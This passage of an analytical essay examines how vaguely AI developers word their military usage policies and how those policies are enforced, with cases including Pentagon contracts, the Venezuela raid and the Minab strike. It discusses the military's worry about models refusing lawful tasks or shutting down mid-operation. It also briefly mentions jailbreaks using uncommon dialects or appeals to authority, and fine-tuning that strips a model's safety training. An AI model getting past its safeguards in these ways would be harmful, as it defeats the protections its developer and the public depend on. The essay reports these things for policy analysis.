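| Trace only undocumented immigrants and short-term visitors | Unclear, because they are not Americans but the surveillance is domestic | Does not cover them | Allows it if the Pentagon's lawyers think it lawful |
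| Trace one American suspected of spying | Probably allows it as counterintelligence | Forbids it if read literally | Allows it with whatever authority the law requires |

OpenAI's public red line concerns "mass" surveillance, but the addendum leaves that word out, so read literally, it stops the army from tracking even a single suspected spy with a warrant. OpenAI probably did not intend this. The obvious way to avoid it is to read "Consistent with applicable laws" as permission for any tracking the law allows, but that would also let the army track everyone else, if its lawyers are right about bought data. The addendum is therefore either stricter than OpenAI seems to want or not much stricter than the law.

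### Whether a red line gives the vendor a veto

The Pentagon objects to red lines mainly over who should make military decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to Common Dreams. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

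This argument is strong because voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can remove the management of an AI company. Some of the Pentagon's critics share the worry. Heidy Khlaaf, now at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that it was "a worrying development" for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility. OpenAI's principles also leave difficult choices about force and privacy to governments, as long as those governments answer to their publics and respect the rule of law.

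There is also a practical objection, which persuaded the appeals court. The majority, in an opinion quoted by Federal Times, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. An officer who uses several suppliers' models would also have to remember what each one refuses.

In his March statement, Amodei replied that the two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas" and that no private company should take part in operational decisions. The distinction is sound because a company that sets such exceptions tells the customer before the sale what its product will not do, while a company with a veto could stop a mission planned for that night. A commander who knows that Claude won't run a fully autonomous weapon can plan to use something else.

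That doesn't fully answer the practical objection, because a filter could misclassify foreign intelligence work as domestic surveillance and block a permitted task at a bad moment. But OpenAI's safeguards could make the same mistake, and OpenAI maintains that it kept "full discretion" over them. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement on the day it blacklisted Anthropic, so fear of an unexpected refusal can't be the whole explanation. That fear would explain more if OpenAI's safeguards never block a lawful use. *All Lawful Use* urged people with access to OpenAI to ask whether they do, and the published excerpts don't answer the question.

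The democratic argument establishes that the Pentagon may insist on its own terms and buy from companies that accept them. Amodei conceded this when he called the choice of contractors "the Department's prerogative". But it doesn't follow that a company must sell on those terms, or that the government may punish one that refuses. The Pentagon had other suppliers. After the May agreements, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense. That is a poor reason to blacklist a company, though it is a good reason to hire eight others.

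The argument also depends on elected officials having decided what is lawful. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can change. Congress has not settled the rules on bought data, and the government has kept its legal reasoning secret. For now, leaving these questions to the law therefore means leaving them to the department that wants to use the model. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* and Laperruque both call for somebody more accountable to settle them, the paper through new statutes and Laperruque through open public debate.

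Until that happens, the former CIA lawyer recommends procedural red lines, which would let the developer review any new kind of use and withdraw its product from a bad one. This would avoid tying limits to weak laws. But it comes much closer to a veto than anything in Anthropic's statements, since the company would judge the military's plans one at a time. It would also be hard to reconcile with Trump's June memorandum, which tells agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable a system they depend on. Two fixed exceptions are a more modest request, but they need more careful drafting because nobody would review the cases that the wording leaves unclear.

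## Whether the ambiguity is deliberate

Unclear wording in a usage policy can come from haste, from disagreement or from design. People who call it "strategic ambiguity" mean design, and their charge amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. The developer could have written a clearer rule at modest cost.
2. The unclear rule benefits the developer.
3. The developer chose the unclear rule for the sake of that benefit.

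Each premise needs its own evidence. To show that the company could easily have written a clearer rule, a critic can point to a clearer text that would have served the same purpose, especially one the company wrote itself. To show a benefit, the critic has to name something the company could do under the unclear rule that a clear one would have prevented or made embarrassing. Motive is the hardest to show. It takes drafts, emails, testimony from people involved, or conduct that the innocent explanations don't predict. Benefit isn't evidence of motive, because a company that forgot to define a word benefits from the vagueness as much as one that left it undefined on purpose, but critics often infer one from the other.

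### What a clearer rule would have cost

The weapons clause in OpenAI's current policy is ten words long: "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". On the same page, a far more detailed rule forbids customers to use OpenAI's models to train competing ones. It lists labels, scores, rankings, preferences, rewards and corrections as forbidden kinds of feedback, applies even to customers who never train the resulting model, and ends with what customers may still do. The weapons clause has no such list and no permitted examples. OpenAI's drafters can evidently write a detailed rule, and they did so where the company's own business was at stake. The changelog shows that OpenAI added "detailed case-by-case requirements" to its rules as early as March 2021.

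Anthropic's red line on mass domestic surveillance was harder to draft. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, a column for the national security site Lawfare, supported the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon but complained that "mass surveillance" is not a term of art in American law. He considered several alternatives. A ban on unlawful surveillance would add nothing to the Pentagon's own position. Limiting Claude to communications surveillance that a statute authorises would leave out satellite images, purchase records and street cameras. His final definition covers covert intelligence-gathering that is done without a warrant or other legal process and is meant to collect bulk data on a large number of Americans.

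Wittes reached that one-sentence definition within a single column, so the wording was easy, but deciding what it should cover was harder. His definition covers acquiring data but not analysing it. Under it, an army that had already bought Americans' location records could ask Claude to trace those Americans, although Anthropic had given such records as an example of what worried it. In November 2026 Anthropic made the opposite choice in its public policy, which now covers "analysis of previously collected data". A developer that leaves a term open may therefore be avoiding a decision that somebody will dislike, and spending more on drafting wouldn't solve that.

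The wording of a contract also depends on the other side. Biddle obtained a document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft that it rejected. If so, the two sides were negotiating the wording, and OpenAI could not simply have chosen the clearest version. It could still have declined to sign, or described the result more accurately to the public.

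### Why an organisation might prefer to be unclear

The phrase "strategic ambiguity" owes much to a 1984 article in *Communication Monographs* by Eric Eisenberg, a communication scholar who disputed the assumption that organisations work best when everyone speaks clearly. He argued that people at work have "multiple, often conflicting goals" (quoted in *The co-presence of clarity and ambiguity in strategic corporate communication*), and that being understood is only one of them.

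Eisenberg described three effects of ambiguity. It promotes "unified diversity", in which people who disagree can support the same statement because each interprets it differently. It makes change easier, since leaders can reinterpret an abstract commitment without visibly breaking it. It also "amplifies existing source attributions and preserves privileged positions", which roughly means that people who already trust a speaker interpret vague statements charitably, and that the speaker can later deny an unwelcome interpretation.

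An AI developer has at least three audiences for its military rules. Defence customers want permission, many employees want limits, and the public wants reassurance. Eisenberg's account predicts that developers will choose phrases all three can accept, and that their revisions will keep a phrase while changing what it covers. It also predicts that a company's admirers and critics will read the same sentence in opposite ways.

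A memo Sam Altman sent to OpenAI's staff just before the company's Pentagon deal fits the first prediction well. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI would seek a contract for any use "except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", with domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples. An employee who admired Anthropic could read this as Anthropic's two red lines, while a Pentagon lawyer could read it as allowing every lawful use that runs in the cloud. But this doesn't settle why Altman chose those words. He also wrote that he hoped to "help de-escalate things", and someone honestly trying to mediate would also look for language both sides could accept.

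Eisenberg takes a fairly favourable view of ambiguity. In *Eric M. Eisenberg, Strategic Ambiguities*, a review of his collected essays, Evans (2009) notes that he never proposed ambiguity as a substitute for accurate information. She also reports that critics faulted him for neglecting power, and she thinks he should say more about ethics, given that his own examples include the "plausible denial" of Oliver North, the US Marine officer who testified to Congress in the 1980s. A 1996 case study by A. Markham, summarised in the Institute for PR's *Ambiguous Communication*, examined ambiguity from the employees' side at a small design company and raised the concern that people low in a hierarchy may not feel free to voice their own interpretation. The same problem arises at an AI developer. Staff may interpret "appropriate human judgment" in several ways, but when a real request comes in, managers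 decide it according to their own interpretation.

Political scientists have a less charitable explanation for vagueness. Courts rely on other officials to carry out their judgments, and research has found that officials are less likely to implement vague opinions than clear ones. *The Value of Vagueness* (Staton and Vanberg, 2008) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why judges write vague opinions anyway. In the model, judges use vagueness to manage uncertainty about how a policy will turn out, much as legislatures do when they leave details to an agency. They also use it to hide likely defiance from the public. But vagueness weakens the pressure on officials to comply, because everyone can see when an official disobeys a clear order.

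A developer whose model runs on a classified network is in a similar position, since it depends on a powerful customer to comply. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the customer would break a clear rule 30 per cent of the time and a vague one 60 per cent of the time. The developer loses 10 points of reputation from an obvious breach of the clear rule and 2 from an arguable breach of the vague one. Its expected loss is then 3 points with the clear rule (0.3 × 10) and 1.2 with the vague one (0.6 × 2). The vague rule is better for the developer's reputation, even though it doubles the number of breaches.

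The result changes if the developer cares about the harm from breaches as well as the bad publicity. If that harm adds 6 points to its loss from each breach, it loses 4.8 points under either rule, and if the harm adds more than 6, the clear rule is better. In this example, a developer that picks vague wording for a customer it can't police either cares little about breaches or doubts that a clear rule would prevent many. The comparison with courts is imperfect. Unlike a judge ruling on officials, a developer earns money from the customers its rules cover, which makes vagueness more tempting, and it can drop them, which makes vagueness harder to excuse.

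### Sarah Shoker's testimony

The closest thing to insider testimony on motive comes from Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, who joined the company in 2021 and often gave feedback on its military usage policies. In an essay published as OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, she wrote that companies' public descriptions of the military uses they allow are "vague by design". She added that vague and frequently changing policies let a company's leaders preserve "optionality", the freedom to decide later.

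She was at OpenAI in January 2024, when it deleted its ban on military use, and has seen how such policies come about, so her opinion of that rewrite deserves more weight than a commentator's. But she says the essay is her opinion and draws only on public reporting. She describes no meeting, draft or instruction, perhaps because a former employee can't. "Vague by design" is therefore an informed conclusion about motive, without evidence that others could check. Her sentence about optionality is more careful. Strictly speaking, it describes an effect, and leaders would have the same freedom if the wording were vague by accident.

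Companies like to say that the military doesn't use their technology for "offensive" or "kinetic" purposes, and she recalls that Google called its object-detection software for Project Maven "non-offensive" in 2018. She leaves open whether companies make such claims to dampen criticism from employees and the public or because they seriously misunderstand how people and machines share authority in war.

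Her inside knowledge also has limits. She left OpenAI in June 2025, before it introduced its approval clause and signed the classified contract, and has no comparable experience of Google, Meta or Anthropic. Her testimony is good evidence that OpenAI benefits from vagueness and moderate evidence that it intended to. Her views on the other three companies are expert opinion.

The White House officials who objected to Anthropic's vague terms had the opposite complaint. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that they worried the terms let the company interpret its rules broadly and so refuse more uses. The officials were hostile to the company, but they were right that it can benefit from vagueness, because an unclear rule lets it refuse uses as well as permit them.

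Anthropic later relied on that latitude in court. In its March 2026 complaint, which Wittes quotes, the company said that the policy had "always prohibited", "by its terms", using its services for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. But since June 2024 the weapons clause had not mentioned the use of weapons. Anthropic could argue that its rule against facilitating violence covered such use, but few customers would have read that rule as applying to autonomous warfare. The company gained from the loose wording, though nothing suggests that its drafters planned this two years earlier.

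### Five innocent explanations

OpenAI said it rewrote its policy in 2024 to make it more readable. But when The Intercept asked whether the new rule against harm covered all military use, OpenAI's spokesman declined to say and repeated the examples in the text. Answering by email would not have made the policy harder to read, so the refusal counts against OpenAI's explanation. So does the current policy's long passage on training, which has the same readers as the weapons clause. The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because OpenAI had also declined to say whether it would enforce the old ban, which was clear. Its press office may just dislike hypothetical questions. Readability is a better explanation for Anthropic's 2025 rewrite of its police rules, which had contained confusing exceptions.

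If drafters stay vague because they can't foresee future uses, their wording should become more specific once those uses arise. But the drone-swarm trial became public in February 2026, and the policy OpenAI posted eight months later kept its ten-word weapons clause unchanged. OpenAI had discussed targeting in its July principles, which can allow a weapon to select targets within limits that people have set. In the post introducing them, it maintained that its red line against directing autonomous weapons was "consistent with" the principles. The two are consistent only if "direct" has a narrow meaning, which OpenAI could have stated in the post but didn't.

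Uncertainty explains Anthropic's weapons clause better, because the company added detail after it had caught people developing drones and missiles with Claude. It doesn't explain "battlefield management", which appeared in the 2023 policy and is still undefined. Uncertainty and strategy can also overlap. Staton and Vanberg list coping with uncertainty as one reason to choose vagueness, and *They are always ambiguous when they don't know how it will turn out* (2023), an article about organisations, observes that ambiguous statements are easier to deny. The vagueness is innocent if the company has no answer yet, and strategic if it has one, or could easily reach one, and withholds it.

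If the vagueness came from compromise inside the company, drafts would contain rival versions, and executives would give reporters conflicting answers about what a rule covers. Under a deliberate strategy, they would all give the same non-answer. OpenAI's principles are the best candidate for compromise. Staff from research, safety, policy and government partnerships helped write them, and a phrase such as "unauthorized or unconstrained" reads like something a large group could agree on. No drafts are public, so this is a guess.

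Shoker provides a little evidence against this explanation for the February contract. Employees of several frontier companies had asked her whether "lawful purposes" was a strong enough protection, and she urged the companies to be more forthright with their staff. If employees had bargained over the phrase, more of them would presumably have known how much protection it gave. More than 560 Google employees signed an open letter in April 2026 against classified military work, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). The letter shows that some Google staff disagree with the company's direction, but not that anyone softened the 2025 principles to accommodate them.

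Lawyers discourage promises that a client may fail to keep, so legal caution should produce hedges in public statements at least as often as in contracts. But OpenAI's public red line on autonomous weapons has no conditions, while its contract forbids the use only where another rule requires human control. In a May 2026 letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) repeated the unconditional version and added that the red lines "are included in our agreement". A cautious lawyer would have mentioned the condition. The hedge in the contract doesn't protect OpenAI either, because it limits the Pentagon's obligations. It looks more like the Pentagon's wording than that of OpenAI's lawyers. Legal caution is most convincing as an explanation in Meta's case, because keeping the ban in its licence preserves a claim against foreign armies.

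Secrecy is a real constraint. The Pentagon redacted much of what it released, and even the government seemed unsure which text was in force. A Justice Department lawyer first told Biddle that the document that included a request for "minimal refusal rates" was the signed contract, then a few hours later told him to disregard that. But a company that is silent because of secrecy should withhold flattering facts as well as awkward ones. OpenAI published clauses of its own choosing in February, and its spokesman later said the company had "never agreed" to the disputed clause and that the final contract did not contain it. The company can evidently discuss the contract when that helps it. This selectiveness fits strategy better than secrecy, although the government may well have approved some disclosures and blocked others.

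### Direct questions and late answers

On 5 May 2026, Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the human rights risks of military AI. Amnesty International's *Global* (2026) reports that only OpenAI had replied by publication. OpenAI's reply, dated a week after the letter, lists the three red lines, the rule on human review of high-stakes decisions, and the ban on illegal uses. It doesn't mention the weapons clause or the approval clause, or explain whether choosing targets counts as directing a weapon. OpenAI left that question open again in July, when it published principles that allow some targeting work but don't define "direct". Anthropic's silence is hard to interpret because it was suing the government over the same subject at the time, and its lawyers may have advised it not to reply.

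OpenAI has twice clarified its position only after criticism. In January 2024 it explained its interest in national security work after The Intercept asked about the deleted ban. In 2026 it published some terms of its Pentagon contract on a Saturday and added surveillance terms on the Monday, after outside observers had immediately questioned the published terms, as CNN reported. The timing alone proves little, because criticism also shows an honest drafter where a text is unclear. It matters more whether OpenAI already knew what it later clarified. The 2024 episode is much better evidence of deliberate ambiguity, because OpenAI already had projects in mind that it thought the old ban might block. In 2026 the contract was three days old, and Altman admitted having rushed it.

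Omissions from a changelog can be accidental too. Anthropic's summary of its 2025 policy left out the new wording on weapons of mass destruction, which a company worried about its image would want to advertise. Carelessness may also partly explain why OpenAI didn't list the removal of its military ban.

The table marks the evidence for and against each explanation of a company's unclear wording, and where it is missing.

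| Explanation | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Against: declined a question about scope in 2024 | Missing | Against: the ban is clear; readers lack the terms of the exemptions | For: replaced confusing police exceptions in 2025 |
| Uncertainty about future uses | Against: kept its weapons wording after the drone trial | Missing | Missing | For: added detail on weapons after misuse. Against: never defined "battlefield management" |
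| Compromise inside the company | For: many teams shaped the 2026 principles. Missing: drafts | Missing: staff disagree, but no drafts are public | Missing | Missing |
| Legal caution | Against: its public promise is bolder than its contract | Missing | For: the ban preserves a licence claim | For, weakly: didn't answer Amnesty during its lawsuit |
| Secrecy | For: the Pentagon redacted its papers. Against: it discloses selectively | Missing: the terms of its May 2026 agreement | Missing: the terms of its exemptions | Against: described its 2024 exceptions without naming agencies |
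| Strategy | For: Shoker's testimony; explained itself in 2024 only after exposure | For: called Maven work "non-offensive". Against: announced and explained the end of its pledge | Against: announced its exemptions | For: claimed a broad reading in court. Against: rejected loose wording at great cost |

OpenAI's column is the fullest partly because reporters and campaigners have questioned the company most. The many gaps in Google's and Meta's columns don't show whether either company was deliberately vague. The charge of ambiguity also doesn't quite fit them, because Google removed its rule on weapons and gave its reasons, and Meta's rule is clear but doesn't apply to everyone.

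The best evidence that Anthropic is not being vague on purpose is that it rejected the Pentagon's draft in February 2026. Anthropic thought the wording would let the Pentagon ignore its safeguards, and the government blacklisted it after it refused. A developer that wanted flexibility could have accepted the draft, kept its customer and told the public that its safeguards were in the contract. The refusal is strong evidence about Anthropic's two red lines, but much weaker evidence about the paragraph that lets it tailor its rules for governments, which stayed the same throughout.

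### Flexibility that the company discloses

All three premises of the charge could be true of a company that has done nothing wrong. A developer may deliberately leave a rule open because it benefits from deciding case by case, and say so publicly. The ambiguity becomes wrong when readers think a rule settles more than it does. A contractor who reads that national security work needs OpenAI's "review and approval" knows that the policy doesn't give the answer and can ask for it. But someone who read "don't harm others" in 2024 could easily have concluded that armies weren't allowed to use the product.

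Developers have legitimate reasons to keep this kind of flexibility. They can't list every system that a defence ministry will propose, and two proposals that look the same on paper may differ in how much control people keep. OpenAI now states that its principles don't exclude offensive military operations. This was unpopular, and a company trying to hide the scope of its rules would be unlikely to volunteer it. This admission weakens the case that OpenAI's current vagueness is deceptive, even though the principles leave a great deal to the company's judgment.

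For this defence to work, a company has to disclose who exercises its discretion, on what grounds, and which limits no customer can negotiate away. OpenAI names some grounds and some fixed limits. Anthropic says that it may tailor its rules for governments and that the decision is its own, but its policy sets no minimum that every contract must keep. Meta has named the governments it exempts but hasn't published the terms. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest after an ethics review suggests that it applies some internal standard to weapons work, but its published principles don't contain one.

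Even full disclosure mainly helps customers, who can ask before they build something. Shoker thinks civilians in conflict zones and ordinary people lose the most. A family living under a drone's flight path can't ask OpenAI for a ruling, and neither can an American whose location data the army has bought. A company that admits it uses its discretion is being more honest with them than one that publishes a vague ban, but the admission gives them no better idea of what the company will allow.

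## What unclear rules do to enforcement

An unclear rule is equally hard to enforce whether or not its author meant it to be unclear. To enforce a usage policy, a developer has to detect a use, decide whether it breaks the rule, and apply a sanction such as a warning or a ban. Unclear wording can cause any of these steps to fail. But some failures that critics blame on vague policies happen because the developer never saw the use, and clearer wording wouldn't have prevented those.

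### From a request to a ban

A developer relies heavily on classifiers to detect forbidden uses on its own service. A classifier typically learns from examples that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden, so the labellers have to settle what a rule means before the software can apply it. If a rule bans "weapons use" and the labellers disagree about whether that includes steering an unarmed drone that flies with armed ones, the classifier will flag some of these requests and miss others because the rule is unclear.

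Enforcement can fail even when a rule is clear. Anthropic's current policy clearly forbids software for targeting, but if a user asks Claude to rank twelve lorries by how soon each will reach a bridge, nothing in the request shows whether the user is a haulage firm or an artillery battery. Users can also disguise what they want. Klyman cites research in which prompts that used uncommon dialects or appealed to authority got past developers' safety filters. In other work, researchers removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples) through the developer's own service.

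If a rule is vague, two reviewers can reach opposite decisions about the same flagged request and both be following the policy. The company can also be lenient with a large customer and strict with a small one without violating the policy, which is roughly what White House officials suspected Anthropic of doing. Reviewers may also need to know whether the customer has a private exception, or whether a person checked the model's output before anyone acted on it, and the conversation may not show either.

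Unclear wording also makes sanctions harder to apply. A customer who loses access over an arguable breach will contest the decision, and a large customer can make the dispute expensive. Under a contract that allows all lawful uses, a developer may have no grounds for a sanction if the use is only arguably illegal. A warning suits doubtful cases better than a ban, because the customer learns how the company interprets the rule and can keep working.

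An example with invented figures shows how vague wording and limited visibility each affect enforcement. Suppose customers send 1,000 requests in a month that the developer would consider forbidden if it knew all the facts. Under a vague rule, the classifier flags 60 per cent of the requests the developer can see, and reviewers confirm half of those. Under a clear rule, the classifier flags 80 per cent and reviewers confirm 90 per cent of those. If the developer can see every request, it catches 300 under the vague rule and 720 under the clear one. If it can see only 5 per cent, it catches 15 and 36 respectively. The developer catches 2.4 times as many requests under the clear rule in both cases, but when it sees only 5 per cent of them, 964 of the 1,000 still get through.

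### Four routes to a model

A developer can see the most about how its model is used on its own service, where it can read prompts and outputs, block a single request or close an account. But Klyman points out that enforcement often requires developers to monitor conversations closely, which could lead to privacy breaches if they protect the data badly.

A developer's rules may not cover customers who use its models through a cloud reseller. The Pentagon reportedly tested OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2023, and access through Microsoft was not subject to OpenAI's policies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. If so, OpenAI's ban on military use did not cover the most obvious military customer, and rewording it would have changed nothing unless Microsoft's terms had changed too.

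On a classified network, only people with security clearances can look at what users do. OpenAI's 27 February agreement has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain what the company can monitor, but The Intercept found that the government had blacked out all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

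Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't monitor how they use the model or cut off their access. Meta's Llama licences require users to indemnify the company against claims that arise from their use. Klyman sees acceptable use policies in general as a way to shift responsibility from developers to users. An indemnity may protect Meta financially, but it doesn't help anyone discover that an army has broken the rule.

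| Route | What the developer can see | What it can stop | Main obstacle to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own service | Prompts, outputs and the account's history | A single request or the whole account | Unclear wording and disguised requests |
| Cloud reseller | Whatever its private agreement with the reseller provides for | The reseller's supply, and perhaps single customers with the reseller's help | Limited visibility, and terms that differ from the developer's |
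| Classified network | What its monitoring and cleared staff are allowed to observe | Requests that its safeguards block, or the contract as a whole | Limited visibility and secret terms |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing, unless somebody reports the use | Nothing by technical means | No visibility |

### The Venezuela operation

In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Caracas. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation. Reuters repeated the claim in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. The military had reportedly obtained the model through Palantir, a data company whose software the Pentagon widely uses.

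Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the report. In a statement carried by the radio station WFMD, a spokesperson declined to comment on any specific operation and said that every use of Claude "is required to comply with our Usage Policies". That requirement doesn't mean Anthropic had checked whether the raid complied.

Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic tried to find out how Claude had been used. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026) repeats an allegation that an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir. NYU Stern's *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic contacted Palantir to raise concerns, then gives Anthropic's reply that the discussion covered only some usage policy questions. But as Reuters (2026) reports the reply, Anthropic was describing its conversations with the US government, and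 said it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon. If Reuters is right, the reply does not settle whether anyone at Anthropic questioned Palantir.

If an employee did have to ask Palantir, Anthropic could not see for itself what its model had done. Its statement that it works "closely with our partners to ensure compliance" would then mean that it relied on those partners for this information.

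Even if Anthropic had learned exactly what Claude did, it would still have had to decide whether the policy allowed it. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* lists the rules that might apply, which ban designing weapons, facilitating violence and "battlefield management applications". If Claude had translated Venezuelan news reports for the planners, the weapons and surveillance rules would hardly apply, though a strict reader might say that the translation facilitated violence. If it had tracked Maduro's guards from building to building, the request would fall under the ban on tracking people without consent. A map showing where the American helicopters were would be harder to classify. It may or may not count as battlefield management, because Anthropic has never defined the term.

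The Pentagon's contract may also have lifted any of these rules. To judge whether the raid broke the policy, an outsider therefore needs to know what Claude did, what "battlefield management" means and what the contract permitted. Anthropic could have published a definition of "battlefield management" at any time. To explain what Claude did and what the contract permitted, it would have needed information from Palantir or the Pentagon, or permission to disclose what it had.

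### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the Iran war, an American airstrike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Claude's role in the strike has not been established. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, credits the Washington Post with first reporting a link. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification", but that report was about the bombing of Iran in general. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) mentions press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

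When Bloomberg asked Amodei in June about Claude's possible role, he said he did not know how the military had used it. He also said such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

The first answer shows a failure of detection. More than three months after the strike, the head of the company could not say whether its product was involved. He may have lacked access, or the Pentagon may have refused to tell him. Either way, wording the company's rules more clearly would not have given him the information.

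His second answer is right about the text. The red line on fully autonomous weapons is reasonably clear, and it doesn't cover targets that an officer approves. People who think Anthropic should have forbidden that use are objecting that the red line is too narrow, which is a different complaint from vagueness.

It is still somewhat unclear what counts as a human decision. An officer might approve eighty targets in an hour, and Anthropic's red line sets no minimum time for each one. Only the military knows how long its officers took. Amodei didn't know how the military had used Claude, so when he said a person had decided, he was presumably relying on the Pentagon's normal procedure.

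He also addressed only the red lines, which are mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's public policy forbids much more, and in 2024 the company said its restriction on designing or using weapons still applied to government customers. Whether target identification complied with the policy depends on what the Pentagon's contract allowed by February 2026, which Anthropic has not published.

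Even if Anthropic had found a breach, it would have had few useful sanctions. The day before the strike, the government had already ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company might have cut the military off sooner than the government planned, but doing so at the start of a war would have confirmed the Pentagon's main complaint about it.

### Whether OpenAI agreed to "minimal refusal rates"

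When a model refuses a request, it enforces a rule without waiting for a reviewer. No other enforcement happens before the use, so a customer that wants fewer refusals is asking for less enforcement at that stage. This is why the dispute over a few words in the Pentagon's papers matters. Biddle found them in contract document P00003, under a heading about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

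There is some evidence that OpenAI accepted this wording. Biddle's Freedom of Information Act request asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers he received was marked as a draft. On 6 February, OpenAI and the government signed a document agreeing to an expanded P00003, and the government's lawyer at first confirmed that this was the text.

OpenAI says it rejected the wording in a draft. Days after withdrawing the confirmation, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and promised to supply the correct one, without giving a date. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested it might be a draft but could not explain why the department had released it. The department's spokesperson then said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower, because it would also be true if a later version had replaced one that contained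 the phrase.

OpenAI attributes the wording to the Pentagon, so the Pentagon probably asked for such a model. Whether OpenAI agreed remains unproven. The 27 February version of the contract keeps the heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. Releasing that paragraph and the final P00003 would probably show whether OpenAI agreed.

The phrase is also vague. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Biddle that it probably means "little or no safeguards", but it could also mean as few refusals as possible within OpenAI's red lines. The military can't use the model for lawful operations unless it refuses less often. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when Biddle's outlet asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and an air force could do little with a model that always refused such requests. A low refusal rate also doesn't prove that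 use is unmonitored, since a developer can let a request through and still record it for review. The Pentagon's wording would be much less worrying if it specified which requests the model should stop refusing.

### Technical safeguards as a substitute for policy text

OpenAI argues that its agreement with the Pentagon doesn't depend mainly on wording. In its February post, OpenAI wrote that other AI companies had reduced or removed their safeguards and "relied primarily on usage policies" in national security work. It listed three protections of its own besides the contract and existing law: the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI controls and updates the classifiers, and staff with security clearances stay involved. The company says these protections let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

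This argument has considerable merit, because a classifier can block a request even from a user who is willing to ignore the written policy. Because OpenAI controls the software, it can also adjust a filter after a doubtful use without ending the contract, as it could for any other customer. Under Trump's June memorandum, however, it may now need the government's approval to do so.

Software can't enforce a rule until somebody decides what the rule means. The engineers who build OpenAI's classifier have to choose whether an order such as "move the drones to the ridge" directs a weapon, and their choice becomes the working definition. The public can't read and criticize the labels on a classifier's training examples as it can a vague sentence in a policy. OpenAI's approach may therefore make enforcement more consistent but the rule harder for outsiders to know.

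Some of OpenAI's limits also depend on facts that a classifier can't detect. The March surveillance terms forbid "deliberate" tracking of Americans, but a table of phone locations looks the same whether the army is tracking Americans on purpose or looking for foreign smugglers. Cleared staff could ask about the purpose, if they are in a position to. According to The Intercept, the contract papers provide for OpenAI engineers to work with combatant commands and help government employees use the system. They would see more than a classifier can detect, but their job is to make the system work for the customer, and the published text doesn't specify whether they must report a suspected breach or to whom.

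OpenAI's safeguards may well work better than a usage policy alone, but the company has so far published too little for outsiders to test its claim. The Intercept (2026) wrote in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal, and that its spokesperson answered questions by sending links to earlier statements. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the added surveillance terms, the two sides had agreed on them but not formally signed them.

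### What developers publish about enforcement

Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 690,000 in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2025). On an earlier page, it reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
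| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |

These figures show that Anthropic enforces its rules on a large scale, but they don't show which rules it enforces. The latest page covers breaches of the usage policy, the terms of service and the company's limits on where customers may be located. A ban for fraud would count the same as a ban for designing a missile. The low share of successful appeals could mean that the bans were sound or that the reviews were cursory. If Anthropic broke the appeals down by clause, a high share of reversals under one clause would suggest that its reviewers find the wording hard to apply.

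Anthropic's threat reports are more informative than the number of bans because they describe particular cases of misuse. Its January 2026 page lists three reports from 2025, including one on an espionage campaign in which attackers used AI to run cyber operations. A customer can learn about the weapons clause, for example, from the missile and drone projects that Anthropic blocked in Yemen, Russia and China. But Anthropic can only describe cases it has detected, so published cases don't show how much misuse goes unnoticed on a network it can't inspect.

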